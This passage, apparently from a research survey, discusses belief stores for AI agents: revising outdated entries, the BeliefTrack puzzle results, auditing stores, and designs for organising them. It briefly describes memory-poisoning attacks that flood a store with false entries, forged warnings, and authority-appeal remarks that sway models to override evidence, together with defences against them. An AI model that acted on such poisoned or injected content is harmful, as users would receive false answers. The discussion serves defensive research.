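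An outdated belief can also be worth keeping. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, restaurant tips should change, but the system still needs the Sydney entry to answer questions about where the user used to live. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore mark each entry as active, needing verification, useful only as history, or superseded. When new evidence replaces an entry, the program follows links to the entries that depended on it and changes their status too.

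This system had the highest accuracy in a test of 300 questions, but the test provides little evidence about the value of following links. When the system did not follow links, its wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, an increase that was not statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test did not include generating them, which is the step that limits Tether.

*MoM* (2026) describes another memory, which keeps the current value of each item along with the values it replaced. In a test with chains of revisions, accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the current value was worked out as each revision arrived, but fell to 25 percent when the model had to work it out from the stored text at question time. Keeping a full history therefore seems to help most when a program has already worked out which entry is current.

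### Whether a model can keep track by itself

A separate store might be unnecessary if models could track evidence within a conversation. In BeliefTrack, the set of puzzles described earlier, a model has to list every rule or circuit fault that the evidence still allows. Xu and colleagues call this skill contextual belief management.

They tried two ways of improving it. First, they instructed the model to keep a record of the valid evidence, ignore everything else and recheck every candidate after a correction. Second, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The reward was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of the two. If the model listed A, B and C when only B and C were possible, the reward was 2/3.

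The table shows the percentage of rule-discovery puzzles on which Qwen3.5-9B made each kind of error.

| Version of the model | Changed without reason | Failed to revise | Swayed by irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Instructed to track beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Trained on these puzzles | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Trained on circuit puzzles | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |

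These rates overstate how often a user would see a failure, because a puzzle counted as failed if the model failed it in any of three runs. If the runs were independent, a 47 percent failure rate would mean about 19 percent in a single run. Three larger models, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, also made mistakes in a pilot study with irrelevant remarks, with error rates between 20 and 47 percent. Newer models may do better.

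The instruction made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B and sometimes made it worse, but it improved the older Qwen2.5-7B on several measures. Training reduced failures by an average of 71 percent across both models and both types of puzzle. It also made the models better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, even though the training examples contained none. The most harmful remarks were appeals to authority that told the model to override the evidence.

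The researchers also asked models to rank all the candidates from most to least likely. Untrained models sometimes ranked a correct candidate first but left it off their list. A store made up of a model's own statements could have the same problem, because a claim may influence the model without appearing in the store.

The program that marks the answers to these puzzles already keeps a perfect list of the remaining candidates, so letting the model read that list would be simpler than training it. Most real questions have no such program, because somebody first has to decide what counts as evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could ignore legitimate corrections from users.

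### Checking that the store is in control

Even when a store is accurate, the model may act on other information. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on the memory of AI agents, distinguishes what an agent has stored from the information that guides its behaviour. It warns that outdated or misapplied information can guide an agent unnoticed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and weights. Revising all of these together is an open problem. For example, if a museum changes its opening time and someone corrects the entry in the store, an old summary may still contain the previous time.

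An auditor can test for this by changing an entry and seeing what else changes. If the auditor changes the stored opening time from nine to ten, the model should give the new time and plan a later visit. If the plan still starts at nine, the store doesn't control that part of the model's behaviour. This tests the condition of use from the first section, which researchers normally test by altering activations. A separate store makes the test much easier because the auditor only has to edit a sentence.

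An attacker can also use this ease of editing to add false entries. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes that an entry should never be more trusted than its source. If an anonymous website has a trust score of 0.2 and the text on it looks 90 percent credible, the entry gets a score of 0.2. An attack that flooded the memory with false entries always succeeded against simpler memories but never against one with this rule. The system also has to track what it derives from untrusted entries. Otherwise, an agent could summarise the anonymous website and store the summary as a trusted conclusion of its own.

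### The cost of rules and checks

Someone has to supply the rules that make a store consistent. BeliefBank's developers took theirs from existing databases of concepts and filtered many of them by hand, for a small set of questions about animals and plants. A language model could write the rules instead, but it would make mistakes, and a wrong rule can change many correct entries. Having a model manage the entries can also be expensive. The memory system ByteRover uses a language model to organise every entry, and its developers concede that the cost may be prohibitive when a lot of new information arrives, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026).

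Checking the whole store is harder still. A store with 240 million entries, like the one built from Wikipedia, has about 29 quadrillion pairs of entries. Checking every pair would miss conflicts that involve more than two claims. Any three of the four claims about John, Pedro and Massaguassú are compatible, but all four together are contradictory. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast in the worst case as the store grows.

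Following recorded links takes much less computation than searching for unknown conflicts. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each new statement in a conversation still rests on what the participants have established. In conversations of up to 2,000 turns, the program found everything that a withdrawn claim affects in less than a microsecond. On one benchmark, it used up to 686 times fewer tokens than a language model working alone. The program is fast because the links are already recorded, so it would miss a conflict between statements that nobody has linked.

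A developer can therefore withdraw conclusions across a whole store, but probably has to limit the search for contradictions to closely related entries or to subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

### Three ways to organise a store

A developer could keep a single store and make all of it consistent, as BeliefBank does. They could also divide the store into compartments that are each consistent but may contradict one another, or let conflicting entries coexist and tag each one with its source, date and context. These designs affect robustness and auditability differently.

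| Design | Robustness | Auditability |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent store | Well-supported claims resist a stray falsehood, but a wrong repair affects every answer | There is one entry to look up, but repairs can erase the signs of an error |
| Separate compartments | Errors stay in one compartment, and so do corrections | Each compartment is easy to check, but the auditor has to know which one the model will use |
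| Tagged entries | The system can discount weak sources and withdraw what depended on them, if the tags are right | The auditor can trace a claim to its source, but also has to test how the system chooses between entries |

Suppose an old leaflet states that two medicines are safe together and a recent warning from a regulator states that they are not. A single consistent store keeps only one of these claims, so every customer gets the same answer. If the store keeps the leaflet's claim, that answer is wrong, and an auditor who reads the store may find no sign of the warning. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a log of discarded claims, but the store then has some of the features of tagged entries.

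If the store has separate compartments, the leaflet might be in a collection of product information and the warning in a collection of safety notices. A customer who asks about side effects may then get the right answer, while one who asks about dosage gets the wrong one. This is the containment discussed earlier, and again a correction in one compartment may not reach the other. An auditor can find the conflict by comparing the collections, which would be much harder if both claims were stored in a model's weights.

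Compartments are more useful when they separate different kinds of claim. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system with four parts, including one for facts about the world, one for the agent's own experiences and one for its opinions, each with a confidence score and a date. An auditor can then see that "the customer prefers tablets" is the agent's judgement, not something the customer said. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), this system scored 64.1 percent on a benchmark with up to 10 million tokens of conversation, while the next best system scored 40.6 percent. That is good evidence that compartments need not harm memory, but the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to false claims.

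A confidence score also doesn't show how or why a belief changed. *Agent Zero Memory* criticises Hindsight for merging opinions in favour of the newest and keeping no versioned record of earlier ones. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) adds that a single score discards the evidence behind it, so when the score falls, the system can't reconstruct why. If confidence in a medicine's safety drops from 0.9 to 0.6, an auditor would want to know whether the drop was due to information from a regulator or from an anonymous user.

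A store with tagged entries keeps both claims about the medicines, each with its source and date. The system needs a rule for choosing between them, such as letting a regulator's warning override a leaflet. If the rule is good, every customer gets the right answer, and an auditor can see both the conflict and how the system resolved it. But if an attacker forges a warning and the system accepts the false tag, the same rule spreads the error to every answer. Tags also help with claims that are true only in some places, such as a dose approved in one country but not in another. A solver that ignored the country would treat these claims as a contradiction and drop one.

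Tagged entries with recorded dependencies seem the best choice where people need to audit a system. They preserve contradictions as evidence, and Tether's results suggest they can also make the system safer. A developer could still require consistency among the entries the model uses for one answer, which takes far less work than requiring it across the whole store. The evidence for this choice is indirect, because none of these studies compares the three designs on the same task.

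Researchers could compare the kinds of store directly by giving one model the same claims in each, then adding one falsehood and later its correction. They could count how many answers the falsehood changed and how many the correction repaired. They could also have auditors read each store and predict the model's answers to new questions. If the auditors did no better than people who had seen only a sample of the model's answers, the store would not have made the system more auditable, however clear its entries were.
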